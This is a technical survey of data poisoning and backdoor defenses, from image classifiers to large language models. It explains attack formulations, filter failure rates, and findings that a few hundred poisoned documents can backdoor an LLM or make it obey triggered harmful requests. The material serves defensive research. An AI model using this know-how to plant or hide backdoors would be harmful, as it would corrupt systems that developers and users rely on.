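# Classifying Data Poisoning Defenses by Timing, Iteration Cost, Attack Coverage and Clean Data Required

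## What data poisoning is and how defenses against it are classified

Data poisoning is tampering with a machine learning model's training data so that the trained model misbehaves. Few organizations collect and label all their training data themselves. Most scrape some of it from the web, buy it from vendors or gather it from users, so an outsider who can add to those sources can add to the training set.

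Researchers described the first data poisoning attack in 2006, against software that writes signatures for detecting computer worms. An attack on spam filters followed in 2008. The attacker sends spam stuffed with words from legitimate mail, so the filter learns to associate those words with spam and starts sending real messages to the junk folder. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also lists incidents outside the laboratory. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay in 2016 after less than a day of conversation with Twitter users, and at about the same time attackers sent millions of emails in attempts to corrupt Gmail's spam filter. Both systems kept learning from new data after release, so attackers could supply some of that data.

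The literature on defenses is large. In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) analyzed 183 papers on defenses against just one type of poisoning, almost all from nine conferences. Defenses can be compared by when they act, how much repeated computation they add, which attacks they stop, and how much verified clean data they need.

### The training pipeline and three types of attack

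A model passes through four stages. During collection, the developer assembles examples and their labels. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters until its outputs fit those labels. During testing, the developer measures accuracy on examples held back from training. In use, the model receives new, unlabeled inputs. Poisoned examples enter the data during collection and cause harm once the model is in use. Testing catches the problem only if the test set contains an input that triggers the misbehavior.

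A developer may train a model from scratch, or download a pretrained model and fine-tune it (train it a little further on a smaller dataset). A developer short of computing power may outsource all the training to another company. That company may be the attacker, with control over far more than the data, and the developer can defend only by examining the finished model or monitoring its inputs.

*Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the attacks with a classifier that labels photos as dogs or parrots. Suppose its training set holds 500 photos of dogs and 500 of parrots.

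An indiscriminate attack lowers the model's overall accuracy. For example, the attacker might swap the labels on 200 of the photos, marking dogs as parrots and parrots as dogs. This tilts the boundary the model learns between the two classes, so the model makes more errors on every kind of photo. Label-flipping requires many altered examples, which a developer may well notice. The attacker can alter fewer photos by also adding noise optimized to do the most harm, but optimizing that noise against a modern network takes a lot of computation.

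A targeted attack makes the model make mistakes on particular inputs that the attacker chose beforehand and does not alter. For example, the attacker may want the model to label one specific photo of a dog as "parrot" while everything else works as before. Test accuracy stays normal, so the developer has no reason to suspect an attack.

In a backdoor attack, the model misbehaves whenever an input contains a pattern chosen by the attacker, called the trigger. For example, if the trigger is a yellow sticker, the attacker pastes it onto ten dog photos in the training set and labels them "parrot". The model learns to recognize dogs and parrots correctly, but it also learns that a yellow sticker means parrot. The attacker can later put a yellow sticker on any dog and get the wrong answer. Unlike the other two attacks, a backdoor attack requires access to the model's input in use as well as to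 the training data.

All three fit one mathematical form, which Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a longer survey, use to organize the attacks. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the clean training data, and let $\mathcal{D}_p^{\delta}$ be the attacker's examples after a modification $\delta$. The victim trains on both together and arrives at parameters

$$\theta^{\star} \in \arg\min_{\theta} \mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D} \cup \mathcal{D}_p^{\delta}, \theta).$$

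The attacker picks $\delta$ with that result in view. An indiscriminate attacker maximizes $L(\mathcal{V}, \theta^{\star})$, the model's loss (its measure of error) on clean examples $\mathcal{V}$. A targeted attacker solves

$$\min_{\delta \in \Delta} \; L(\mathcal{V}, \theta^{\star}) + L(\mathcal{V}_t, \theta^{\star}),$$

where $\Delta$ is the set of permissible modifications and $\mathcal{V}_t$ holds the chosen inputs with the labels that the attacker wants for them. The first term keeps ordinary accuracy high and the second pulls the targets to the wrong answer. For a backdoor attack the formula stays the same, except that the inputs in $\mathcal{V}_t$ carry the trigger.

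The attacker's problem is hard to solve because $\theta^{\star}$ depends on $\delta$ through an entire training run. Solving it directly by gradient methods involves inverting a matrix, which takes computation that grows with the cube of the number of parameters. Attackers therefore use shortcuts, such as a fixed sticker, which needs no optimization and so is practical for an attacker with little time or computing power.

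### Clean and altered labels

In the sticker example, the attacker changed labels, so a person looking through the dataset would find dogs labeled "parrot". In a clean-label attack, every altered example still has its correct label, so that person would find no such errors. The threat is realistic wherever someone other than the attacker does the labeling. For instance, anyone can submit a file to a malware-scanning service, but antivirus software assigns the label.

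A correctly labeled photo can still poison a model. A neural network first converts a photo into a list of numbers, its features, and then classifies the features. In a technique called feature collision, the attacker adds faint noise to a photo of a parrot until its features nearly match those of a dog photo the attacker wants misclassified. The altered photo still looks like a parrot to a person and is labeled as one, but a model that learns to classify its features as "parrot" will classify the dog as a parrot too. This works when the developer fine-tunes only the final classifying layer. If training also updates the part that computes the features, the two photos' features stop matching and the attack fails, so attacks on models trained from scratch rely on more intensive optimization. Backdoor attacks can also use correctly labeled examples, but Vassilev and colleagues note that these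 clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned examples than ordinary backdoor attacks.

### Poison rate, attack success rate and clean accuracy

Researchers describe most experiments with three numbers. The poison rate is the share of the training set that the attacker altered or added, so ten stickered photos among 1,000 make a poison rate of 1%. The attack success rate is the share of the attacker's chosen inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. If the attacker shows the model 200 new dogs with stickers and it calls 190 of them parrots, the rate is 95%. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on unaltered test inputs.

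Abad and colleagues found that 1% and 5% are the most common poison rates in papers on backdoor defenses. But the same rate can mean different things depending on the dataset. CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photos, has 100 classes, so an attacker who poisons every image of one class alters only 1% of the dataset. That is also the highest rate possible for a clean-label attacker confined to that class.

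A defense against targeted or backdoor attacks has to keep the attack success rate low and clean accuracy high. Both measures are needed because a defense can easily bring the attack success rate to zero by ruining the model, which would show up as a loss of clean accuracy. For an indiscriminate attack, that loss is itself the harm. Abad and colleagues found that about 65% of the defenses at AI conferences and 80% of those at security conferences were published with an attack success rate, but only about 48% and 39% with a clean accuracy, so some published successes are hard to interpret.

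### What a defense can produce

Defenses against the yellow sticker can differ in what they produce. One produces a filtered dataset, the 1,000 photos minus those that look suspicious, ready for ordinary training. Another produces a robustly trained model by running a modified training procedure on the full, still poisoned dataset. A defense that examines a finished model may produce only an alarm that the model contains a backdoor. This helps someone choosing between downloaded models, but a developer who has only this model still has nothing to deploy. Another defense produces a repaired model by removing the association between sticker and parrot from the parameters. Finally, a defense may leave the data and model unchanged and produce a screened input, either by rejecting the photo of the stickered dog when it arrives or by covering the sticker before the photo reaches the model.

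Only some of these products are useful against a given attack. Screening for triggers cannot help against an indiscriminate attack, because the inputs the model receives in use are ordinary and the fault is in the model.

### How published schemes sort defenses

Surveys and benchmarks have classified defenses by several principles. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) classifies them by method. Defenses in the first category detect poisoning in the data or in a trained model, those in another repair a poisoned model, and those in the last train the model in a way that stops the poison from taking effect. This classification is close to a list of the products above, and it doesn't specify what the defender must have.

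*Wild Patterns Reloaded*, by Cinà and colleagues, divides more than 70 defenses into six groups and records, for each defense, whether the defender has the training data, has a separate set of clean examples, controls the training procedure, and has access to the model's parameters.

| Group | What the defender does | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|
| Training data sanitization | Removes suspect examples before training | The training data; in a few cases clean examples too |
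| Robust training | Alters the training procedure to limit the influence of malicious examples | The training data, control of training and access to the parameters; no clean examples |
| Model inspection | Decides whether a model is compromised | Varies widely |
| Model sanitization | Cleans a compromised model | Varies; often the ability to retrain or fine-tune |
| Trigger reconstruction | Recovers the trigger from the model | Varies; never control of the training procedure |
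| Test data sanitization | Filters or cleans inputs in use | Varies; possible even where the defender can only send queries to the model |

The requirements are uniform in the first two groups but vary in the other four. Knowing which group a defense belongs to is therefore little help in judging whether a particular defender could run it, if the defense works on a finished model.

Other schemes classify defenses by when they act. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a software benchmark for backdoor attacks and defenses, first used three stages (pre-training, in-training and post-training) and later added a fourth, inference, for defenses that act on inputs while the model is in use. Of the 32 defenses in its table, 18 act after training, six at inference, five before training and three during it. Abad and colleagues use the three-stage version and also find that most defenses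 in the wider literature act after training (nearly 60%), while 33% act during it.

Schemes that classify defenses by stage disagree about individual methods, although stage seems the most objective principle. For example, spectral signatures, a defense from 2018, looks for poisoned examples in the features of a network trained on the suspect data. Cinà and colleagues list it under training data sanitization, which happens before training, while Abad and colleagues list it as in-training and Wu and colleagues as post-training. The defender trains a model, uses it to find suspicious examples, deletes them and trains again, so each classification is correct depending on which training run one counts from.

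Abad and colleagues add three further axes: domain, execution stage and task. Domain is where the defense looks for anomalies, which can be in the inputs, the internal features or the parameters. Execution stage separates online defenses, which work while the model is running and usually have to be quick, from offline ones, which don't have that time limit. Task is whether the defense detects malicious examples, detects a backdoor in a model, or removes the backdoor.

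Vassilev and colleagues' NIST taxonomy groups mitigations by attack instead, with separate lists for availability poisoning (their name for indiscriminate attacks), targeted poisoning and backdoor poisoning. They credit the framework in *Wild Patterns Reloaded* as their inspiration. Readers who know which attack they are worried about can go straight to the relevant list, but the same technique can appear on more than one. For example, training many models on separate parts of the data and combining their predictions by vote is listed under both availability and backdoor poisoning.

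Cinà and colleagues come closest to covering the four properties in their shorter article. They sort defenses into those applied before, during and after training, state what data and access each kind requires, and note that most defenses work against only one attack. They leave out iteration cost, which none of the other schemes treats as a separate property either. Abad and colleagues complain that papers on defenses rarely report running time, and recommend that every paper compare it with the running time of training without a defense.

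### The four properties

The four-way comparison draws timing, attack coverage and data needs from these schemes and adds computation. Each property answers a question about a defense.

Timing is the stage at which a defense acts, which can be before training, during training, on the trained model, or on inputs when the model is in use. In less clear cases, such as spectral signatures, the stage depends on what the defender ultimately judges or changes. If that is the dataset for the final model, the defense acts before training, even if the defender had to train a throwaway model first. That extra training run counts toward the defense's iteration cost.

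Iteration cost is the amount of repeated computation a defense adds to one ordinary training run. The term is not standard in the literature. Here it covers extra training runs, rounds of filtering and retraining, and extra optimization steps, including repeated passes of an input through the model. This report counts repetitions rather than seconds because seconds depend on the hardware and few papers give them. At the low end of the scale, a single light pass over the data adds almost no computation. The next levels are a short fine-tuning of the finished model, one additional full training run, and several additional runs. At the high end, Vassilev and colleagues mention a detector of backdoored models whose preparation requires training thousands of other models.

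Attack coverage describes which attacks a defense stops and how strong the evidence is. It specifies the types of attack, whether the poisoned examples may have clean labels, and the highest poison rate at which the defense still works. The evidence is weakest when the designers only assume what the attack will look like, for example that the trigger is small and always in the same place. Tests against actual attacks are stronger evidence, especially if they include an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defense. The strongest evidence is a certificate, a proof that a prediction cannot change unless the attacker alters more than a stated number of training examples. If the certificate for one dog photo states five, no tampering with five or fewer of the 1,000 training photos can change that prediction to "parrot".

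Defenses also differ in how large a verified set they need. A verified set consists of examples that the defender has checked and treats as clean. The requirement ranges from none, through a handful of examples per class, to a sizable fraction of the training set, and some methods also need known poisoned examples. The tables of Cinà and colleagues and of Wu and colleagues record this requirement as a yes or a no, so they don't distinguish between checking 20 photos and checking 5,000. Here, "none" means none beyond the trusted examples a developer needs to measure clean accuracy.

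How the defender checked the data also matters. Someone who compares each photo with its label will catch the stickered dogs marked "parrot" but will approve the parrot photo from the feature-collision attack, because its label is correct.

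## Defenses that act before or during training

A defense that acts before training changes the dataset and can leave the learning algorithm as it is. The defender must hold the data, be able to inspect it, and be free to delete some of it. A defense that acts during training leaves the poisoned examples in place and changes how the model learns from them, so the defender must control the learning algorithm, including the objective it minimizes and how far a single example can move the parameters.

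Someone who receives a finished model can't use defenses that act before or during training. The association between sticker and parrot is already in the parameters, and deleting the stickered photos from the dataset doesn't change them. A recipient who also has the training data could use it only by training a new model. A developer who outsources the training is in the same position. A developer who fine-tunes a downloaded model controls the data and the algorithm only during fine-tuning, so these defenses can work against poison introduced then but not against poison that was already in the model.

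### Spectral signatures

In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) proposed a filter for users who train their own classifiers on data from an outside source. The filter looks for a statistical trace that backdoored examples leave in a network's features.

CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, has 50,000 small training photos, with 5,000 in each of ten classes. Suppose an attacker adds 500 photos of planes, each with a few pixels altered as the trigger, and labels them "bird". The bird class now holds 5,500 images. The defender assumes that at most 500 images are poisoned but doesn't know which ones, which class they are in, or what the trigger looks like.

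1. Train a network on the whole suspect dataset in the ordinary way. This network learns the backdoor.
2. Take one class, run each of its images $x_i$ through the network, and record the features $R(x_i)$ from one of the last layers.
3. Compute the class's average feature vector $\hat{R}$ and subtract it from each image's features. Stack the results into a matrix with one row per image.
4. Find the matrix's top right singular vector $v$, which is the direction along which the images of this class differ most.
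5. Give each image an outlier score, $\tau_i = \left((R(x_i) - \hat{R}) \cdot v\right)^2$, which is large for images far from the average in that direction.
6. Delete the images with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the assumed number of poisons. Here that is 750.
7. Do the same for every other class, then train a new network from scratch on what is left.

At best, the 750 images deleted from the bird class are the 500 planes and 250 real birds. The filter also deletes 750 clean images from each of the other nine classes, because the defender doesn't know that those classes are clean. In total, it deletes 7,000 good images, or 14% of the original dataset. Accuracy falls less than one might expect. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) reports that when the method was run on an unpoisoned CIFAR-10 set, it deleted 15%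 of the images and accuracy fell from 92.0% to 90.9%.

The assumed number of poisoned images matters more than the quality of the scores. If the attacker added 1,000 images and the defender assumed 500, at least 250 poisoned images remain even if the scores are perfect. Tran and colleagues found that 250 were enough to install most of their backdoors.

Why should the poisons stand out along $v$? Let $p$ be the share of poisons in the class, $\Sigma_D$ and $\Sigma_W$ the covariance matrices of the clean and poisoned features (how each group spreads around its own average), and $\Delta$ the difference between the two averages. The covariance of the mixed class is

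$$\Sigma = (1-p)\,\Sigma_D + p\,\Sigma_W + p(1-p)\,\Delta\Delta^{\top}.$$

The last term is extra spread that exists only because the class contains two groups, and all of it lies along the line between their averages. When it is large enough, the direction of greatest spread has to point roughly along that line, and the poisons end up at the far end. Tran and colleagues proved that this works whenever

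$$\lVert \Delta \rVert^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{p},$$

where $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance of either group in any direction. With 500 poisons among 5,500 images, the averages must be about 8 standard deviations apart for the guarantee to hold. With 50 poisons among 5,050 images, they must be about 25 apart. The condition is sufficient rather than necessary, so the filter may well work below it, but the guarantee gets weaker as the attacker uses fewer poisons.

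Tran and colleagues could tell backdoored images from clean ones using statistics of the network's features, but not using the same statistics of the raw pixels. A trigger may cover only a few pixels, but it predicts the label perfectly, so training amplifies it. In one experiment, the top singular value for clean cat images was 1,017, and adding backdoored cars raised it to 1,884, while the second-largest rose only from 892 to 1,031.

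Their results were strong for 2018. In the attacks they reported in the main text, the backdoored network gave the attacker's answer on 74% to almost 100% of triggered images. After one round of filtering and retraining, that rate was within about one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data, and clean accuracy stayed between 92% and 93%. In the worst case, filtering left 57 of the 250 poisoned images in the data, but the retrained network gave the attacker's answer on only 2% of triggered images.

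Those attacks all used a small, visible trigger and wrong labels. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the filter on correctly labeled poisons with no visible trigger. The test favored the filter by identifying the poisoned class in advance and allowing it to flag 135 images to find 100 poisons. The filter still found none in most class pairs, and about half in the best one.

Qi and colleagues then designed adaptive attacks meant to stop poisoned examples from forming a separate group in the features. Against a simple patch trigger, the filter removed 98% of the poisons and the attack success rate fell to 1.3%. Against the two adaptive attacks, it removed 10% and 13%, and the success rates after retraining were 93% and 62%. SPECTRE, a stronger filter built on the same idea, removed at least 96% of the poisons in all six ordinary attacks and at most 7% in the adaptive ones. Better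 statistics therefore help a lot only when the poisoned and clean examples form separate groups.

In the same experiments, the share of poisons removed was a poor predictor of whether the backdoor survived. Spectral signatures removed 88% of the poisons in one attack, but the attack still worked 72% of the time. In another attack, it removed only 64%, and the success rate dropped to 1%.

### A filter "before training" that needs a trained model

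Spectral signatures counts as a defense that acts before training, but it first requires a complete training run on the suspect data. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), which adapts the method from images to program code, also starts by training a code model on the suspect data.

This filter is classed as a defense that acts before training because it changes the training data, but it needs a trained network to identify suspicious examples. A company that collects and sells data therefore can't use it unless the company can also train a network. A developer whose training run takes months gets the list of suspicious examples only after the first run ends, unless a smaller stand-in network learns the same backdoor.

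The filter also works only if the first network has learned the backdoor. Tran and colleagues' filter missed 57 poisons in the case where the network had learned the backdoor least well, with a 74% success rate.

A defender can run the filter before any training on the suspect data by taking features from a network that someone else has already trained on other data. But that network has never learned the trigger, so its features don't amplify it, and filtering on them may work no better than filtering on raw pixels. Filters for language models often use such features despite this drawback.

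### Anti-backdoor learning

In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) detect poisoned examples and correct for their effect in a single training run. They assume that the defender fully controls training but has no information about which examples are poisoned or how many there are.

The method relies on a network learning "yellow sticker means parrot" much faster than it learns what parrots look like, because the sticker is always the same. Li and colleagues poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks and tracked the loss on clean and backdoored images separately. The loss on the backdoored images fell faster in all nine cases, and in six it was almost zero after two epochs (passes through the training data). It fell faster still for stronger attacks. An attacker could try to evade the method with a backdoor that is slower to learn, but such a backdoor usually needs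 more poisoned images to work.

Li and colleagues give two reasons why it isn't enough to stop after a few epochs and delete the examples with the lowest loss. First, some backdoored examples keep a high loss and escape deletion, and because certain attacks succeed with as few as 50 or 100 poisons, those that remain are sufficient. Second, if training goes on for longer, many clean examples also reach a low loss and the filter starts removing them. Their method addresses the first problem by using the examples it catches to counteract the ones it misses, and the second by keeping the losses of clean and backdoored examples apart.

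Let $\ell$ be the loss on an example $(x, y)$, $\gamma$ a threshold, and $t$ the current epoch. The network minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}^t = \begin{cases} \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\operatorname{sign}(\ell - \gamma)\cdot \ell\right] & \text{for } 0 \le t < T_{te} \\[4pt] \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\hat{\mathcal{D}}_c}[\ell] - \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\hat{\mathcal{D}}_b}[\ell] & \text{for } T_{te} \le t < T. \end{cases}$$

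In the experiments, $\gamma$ is 0.5, the switch comes at epoch $T_{te} = 20$, and training ends at $T = 100$. Before the switch, an example with a loss above 0.5 is learned normally. Once its loss drops below 0.5, the sign flips and the update pushes the loss back up. The losses of clean examples end up near the threshold, while those of backdoored examples fall fast enough to pass below it. At epoch 20, the defender takes the 1% of examples with the lowest loss as the suspected backdoor set $\hat{\mathcal{D}}_b$ and treats the rest, $\hat{\mathcal{D}}_c$, as clean. From then on, the network learns $\hat{\mathcal{D}}_c$ as usual and unlearns $\hat{\mathcal{D}}_b$ by adjusting its parameters to increase its loss on those examples.

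If 5,000 of 50,000 training images are poisoned, the isolated 1% is 500 images. Even if all 500 are poisoned, the network keeps learning from the other 4,500 poisons. The method can still work because all 5,000 link the same trigger to the same class, so unlearning that link on 500 examples weakens it for the rest. Isolating more than 1% lowers the attack success rate further but also makes the network unlearn more clean images, which reduces accuracy.

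Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the method reduced the average attack success rate from 97.73% to 7.69%, though the three hardest attacks still succeeded 16% to 30% of the time. Clean accuracy averaged 84.76%, compared with 83.55% for the undefended models. On a dataset with no poison, the method lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. With half the training set poisoned, it kept the success rates of four attacks between 5% and 27%. With 70% poisoned, two of the four rose above 60%, though Li and colleagues remark that such a dataset should not be used for training.

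Later work found settings where networks do not learn the backdoor before the ordinary task. Contrastive learning trains a network to recognize when two altered copies come from the same image, without using labels. *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) reports that anti-backdoor learning caught 92.8% of the poisons when the network trained on labels but 2.4% when it trained contrastively, because the backdoor and the ordinary task then develop together. The method is even less suited to pretrained language models. *Setting the Trap* (2023) reports that their pretraining on language lets them learn the task before the backdoor, so the examples with the lowest loss are mostly clean. The defender therefore unlearns the wrong examples, and the attack success rate stays high.

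### Clipping gradients and adding noise

Both defenses so far have to find at least some of the poisoned examples. Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, tried to defend a model without finding any. During training, each example produces a gradient, the direction and size of the change it would make to the model's parameters. They measured these gradients under several forms of poisoning and found that poisoned examples tend to produce larger gradients than clean ones, pointing in different directions. If so, limiting each example's effect on the parameters should weaken the poisoned examples most, even if no one knows which they are.

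They used an existing algorithm from the field of differential privacy, which tries to keep a model from depending much on any one person's data. As Goldblum and colleagues explain, a model like that can't depend much on any one poisoned example either. For an example with gradient $g_t$, the update is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t \left( \frac{g_t}{\max\left(1, \lVert g_t \rVert_2 / C\right)} + z_t \right), \qquad z_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I),$$

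where $\eta_t$ is the step size, $C$ the clipping norm and $z_t$ random noise whose strength $\sigma$ sets. With $C = 4$, a gradient of length 20 keeps its direction but shrinks to length 4, and a gradient of length 3 passes through unchanged. When the algorithm trains on a batch of examples, it clips each example's gradient separately. The noise then blurs whatever common direction the poisons have left. Hong and colleagues chose settings that gave no meaningful privacy, since they wanted only the resistance to poisoning.

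The results depend heavily on how many poisons the attacker uses. The defense did well on simple tasks against a clean-label targeted attack that inserted a single poison while a clean model was being updated. The attack success rate fell from 47% to 9% on a model of customer purchases, and to zero on a small network for clothing images. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 50% to 21%, but the model lost 48% of its accuracy with clipping alone. Adding noise gave the same protection with a 15% loss of accuracy.

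Clipping alone did not stop an attacker who could use several poisons. The attack still succeeded at least 94% of the time at every setting, because clipping limits the effect of each poison but the effects add up. Clipping did raise the number of poisons needed for a successful attack from about one to more than five. Strong noise reduced the success rate to 7%, but the model lost three quarters of its accuracy.

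Hong and colleagues also tested indiscriminate attacks, which neither spectral signatures nor anti-backdoor learning addresses. With random label-flipping at 40 poisons per 100 clean examples, clipping reduced the relative loss of accuracy from 2.8% to 1.1%. Clipping didn't help against a stronger attack that added thousands of copies of three unusual images to the training set. They call that attack unrealistic, which seems fair, since a search for duplicates would find it.

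*Witches' Brew* (2020) found that an attacker who knows how much noise the defender adds can design the poisons to account for it and recover much of the attack's lost effect. *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (2023), however, reported that clipping with noise did reduce backdoor attacks. The method needs no list of suspected examples and no verified clean data, but the defender must choose the clipping norm $C$ and the noise level $\sigma$. The right $C$ is hard to choose without knowing the attack, and a bad combination may even keep the model from learning ordinary images while it still learns the repetitive trigger. Training many models on separate parts of the data and letting them vote also limits each example's influence, with the advantage that it provides robustness certificates.

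### Data filters for language models

Developers pretrain large language models on web text, then fine-tune them on a much smaller set of instructions and answers. Filtering the data is the obvious defense at both stages. The filters in use differ mainly in what they check.

The simplest keyword filter removes every text that contains an item from a list. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) used a version that needs no list. It counts how often each word occurs in the suspect data and in a reference dataset, and flags examples whose words are unusually frequent in the suspect data. This method suits triggers made of rare words or odd strings, but it has little to detect when the trigger is made of ordinary words or a style of writing.

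An embedding filter compares texts by their approximate meaning. A ready-made encoder turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers, and the filter searches these for outliers or clusters. *From Theory to Practice* (2025) describes screening the examples that a user places in a model's prompt by encoding each text with a small sentence encoder, rescaling the numbers, and applying singular value decomposition to find the directions of greatest variation. This procedure works like spectral signatures but skips the first training run. Other filters adapt to the suspect data. CUBE, for example, trains a small encoder on it and then looks for clusters. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) found mixed results for CUBE, which works well when the trigger is a change of style but has almost no effect when the attacker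 uses several triggers or correct labels.

In a model-judged filter, another language model reads the examples and decides which to remove. The defender can ask it to grade each example for safety and relevance, or to read a sample, list suspicious themes, and remove whatever matches them. This filter can catch a harmful instruction written in normal words, which the other filters would probably miss, but it has no evidence of poisoning to detect when each example is harmless by itself.

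These filters can work well against attacks with a recognizable trigger. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a filter that computes the gradient each fine-tuning example would produce in the model and removes examples whose gradient spreads evenly over many directions. It uses the pretrained model unchanged, so it needs no training run on the suspect data. With 10% of the examples poisoned, it caught every poisoned example in all 16 combinations of dataset and attack, and the attack success rate after fine-tuning was zero. Its published scores imply that a little under half of the examples it removed on one dataset were clean. A competing filter missed about one in nine poisoned examples on that dataset, and the backdoor still failed.

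All four attacks in that test taught the model to add the same malicious link to its answers. Detection is much less effective against poisons that read like ordinary data. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested several anomaly detectors and a model judge on poisoned examples written as normal question-and-answer pairs for the task. Most configurations found none of them, and even the best missed more than half.

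Developers filter pretraining data to remove low-quality text, but these filters are close to useless against poisoning. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) ran three published sets of poisoned text and their clean counterparts through such filters, and the share of poisoned text that survived was always within 6.4 percentage points of the share of clean text. A filter that measures how predictable a text is responded slightly to one set, whose trigger was a rare word, but the published pipelines leave that filter out. On Poison Fountain, a body of deliberately corrupted text, a quality classifier from one well-known pipeline was worse than no filter, because it rated 43% of that text good enough to keep, against 11% of real English web pages.

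### How many poisons a filter can afford to miss

Until recently, most researchers described attacks on pretraining by poison rate, the share of the training data that is poisoned. This made large models look safer, because 0.1% of a very large dataset is more text than most attackers could plant. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on the poison rate. They pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, giving the larger models proportionally more text, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. The attack succeeded if the finished model also produced gibberish after the phrase.

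The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents but not with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data, which totaled 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned a model to obey harmful requests that included a trigger. The number of poisoned examples determined whether the attack worked, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

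If the attacker plants $N$ documents and the filter misses a share $m$ of them, $mN$ remain. If 100 are known to be too few for the attack to work, the defender needs $m \le 100/N$.

| Documents planted | Share of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens | Highest miss rate that leaves 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.00016% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 0.00065% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 0.0065% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.065% | 0.1% |

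A mediocre filter is enough against an attacker who plants the minimum number of poisoned documents. But planting more takes little effort, and the defender doesn't know $N$. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could poison about 0.27% of a common pretraining dataset through Wikipedia alone. In the 13-billion-parameter model's data, that share would be over 400,000 documents of the length they used, and to stop the attack the filter could miss only about one in 4,000.

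For comparison, *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for datasets of images and text, caught 98.4% of poisons on average over 19 poisoned datasets. Even at that high rate, it would miss 250 poisons if the attacker planted about 15,600, or 0.01% of the tokens. It also flagged 5.4% of the clean examples. In a collection of 100 million documents, that would mean 5.4 million false alarms for about 15,000 real poisons, or about 350 to one, which is too many to check by hand. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) makes the same point about documents that a model looks up to answer questions. When poisons are rare, false alerts outnumber true ones unless the false-positive rate is extremely low. An attacker needs no more poisons for a larger dataset, so the filter doesn't have to catch a higher share of them, but it will raise more false alarms.

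These figures are rough because they are based on a threshold from one simple backdoor and on the assumption that all documents are equally easy to catch. A more complicated behavior might need more poisons. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor, and they did not test whether theirs would survive the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Still, tests of filters at poison rates of 1% or 5% are little help in predicting how they would do at 0.00016%, especially for filters that need enough poisons to form a cluster.

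Fine-tuning sets are small, so an attacker can poison 1% of one with very few examples. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) added 10 poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones to make models insert a chosen name, place, animal or year whenever they did a particular writing task. Under the configuration most favorable to the attacker, 11 of 12 models did so more than 70% of the time. The attack used no trigger phrase that a filter could find. The models were trained to predict only the answers in the data. Training them to predict the instructions as well substantially reduced the attack's success.

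Filters also face attacks that their designers never considered. Draganov and colleagues tested 11 data-level defenses, including keyword, embedding and model-judged filters, against a new attack on fine-tuning data. None reliably stopped it, even when the defender knew exactly how the attack worked.

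## Defenses that act on a trained model

A developer who downloaded a model or outsourced its training can still test whether the model contains a backdoor, repair the model, or screen its inputs during use.

These jobs require different levels of access to the model. Searching a model for a backdoor usually involves computing gradients through the network, and repairing the model means changing its parameters, so both require access to the parameters. Screening can work through queries alone if the model returns a probability for every class, not just its top answer. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sorts defenses on trained models into much the same jobs but describes all of them as requiring full access, which is too strict for screening. In most cases the defender also needs a small set of data verified as clean.

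### Finding a backdoor by reconstructing its trigger

If a model contains the yellow-sticker backdoor, changing the few pixels under a sticker is enough to make it label any photo "parrot". Without the backdoor, a single patch that worked on every photo would have to be much larger. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) tests for this difference. For each label, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign that label to all images, then checks whether one label's patch is far smaller than the others.

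A patch consists of a pattern $\Delta$, which holds colors, and a mask $m$, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Stamping the patch on an image $x$ gives

$$x'_{i,j,c} = (1 - m_{i,j})\, x_{i,j,c} + m_{i,j}\, \Delta_{i,j,c},$$

where $i,j$ is the pixel's position and $c$ the color channel. A mask value of 1 replaces the pixel completely and a value of 0 leaves it alone. Write $A(x, m, \Delta)$ for the stamped image, $f$ for the network and $\ell$ for the loss. For a label $y_t$, the defender solves

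$$\min_{m,\Delta} \; \ell\big(y_t, f(A(x, m, \Delta))\big) + \lambda \lvert m \rvert \quad \text{for } x \in X,$$

where $X$ is a set of clean images and $\lvert m \rvert$ is the sum of the mask's values. The first term rewards patches that make the network answer $y_t$, and the second penalizes large ones. Wang and colleagues adjust the weight $\lambda$ during the search so that the patch keeps working on more than 99% of the images. The search runs once per label, so its cost grows with the number of labels.

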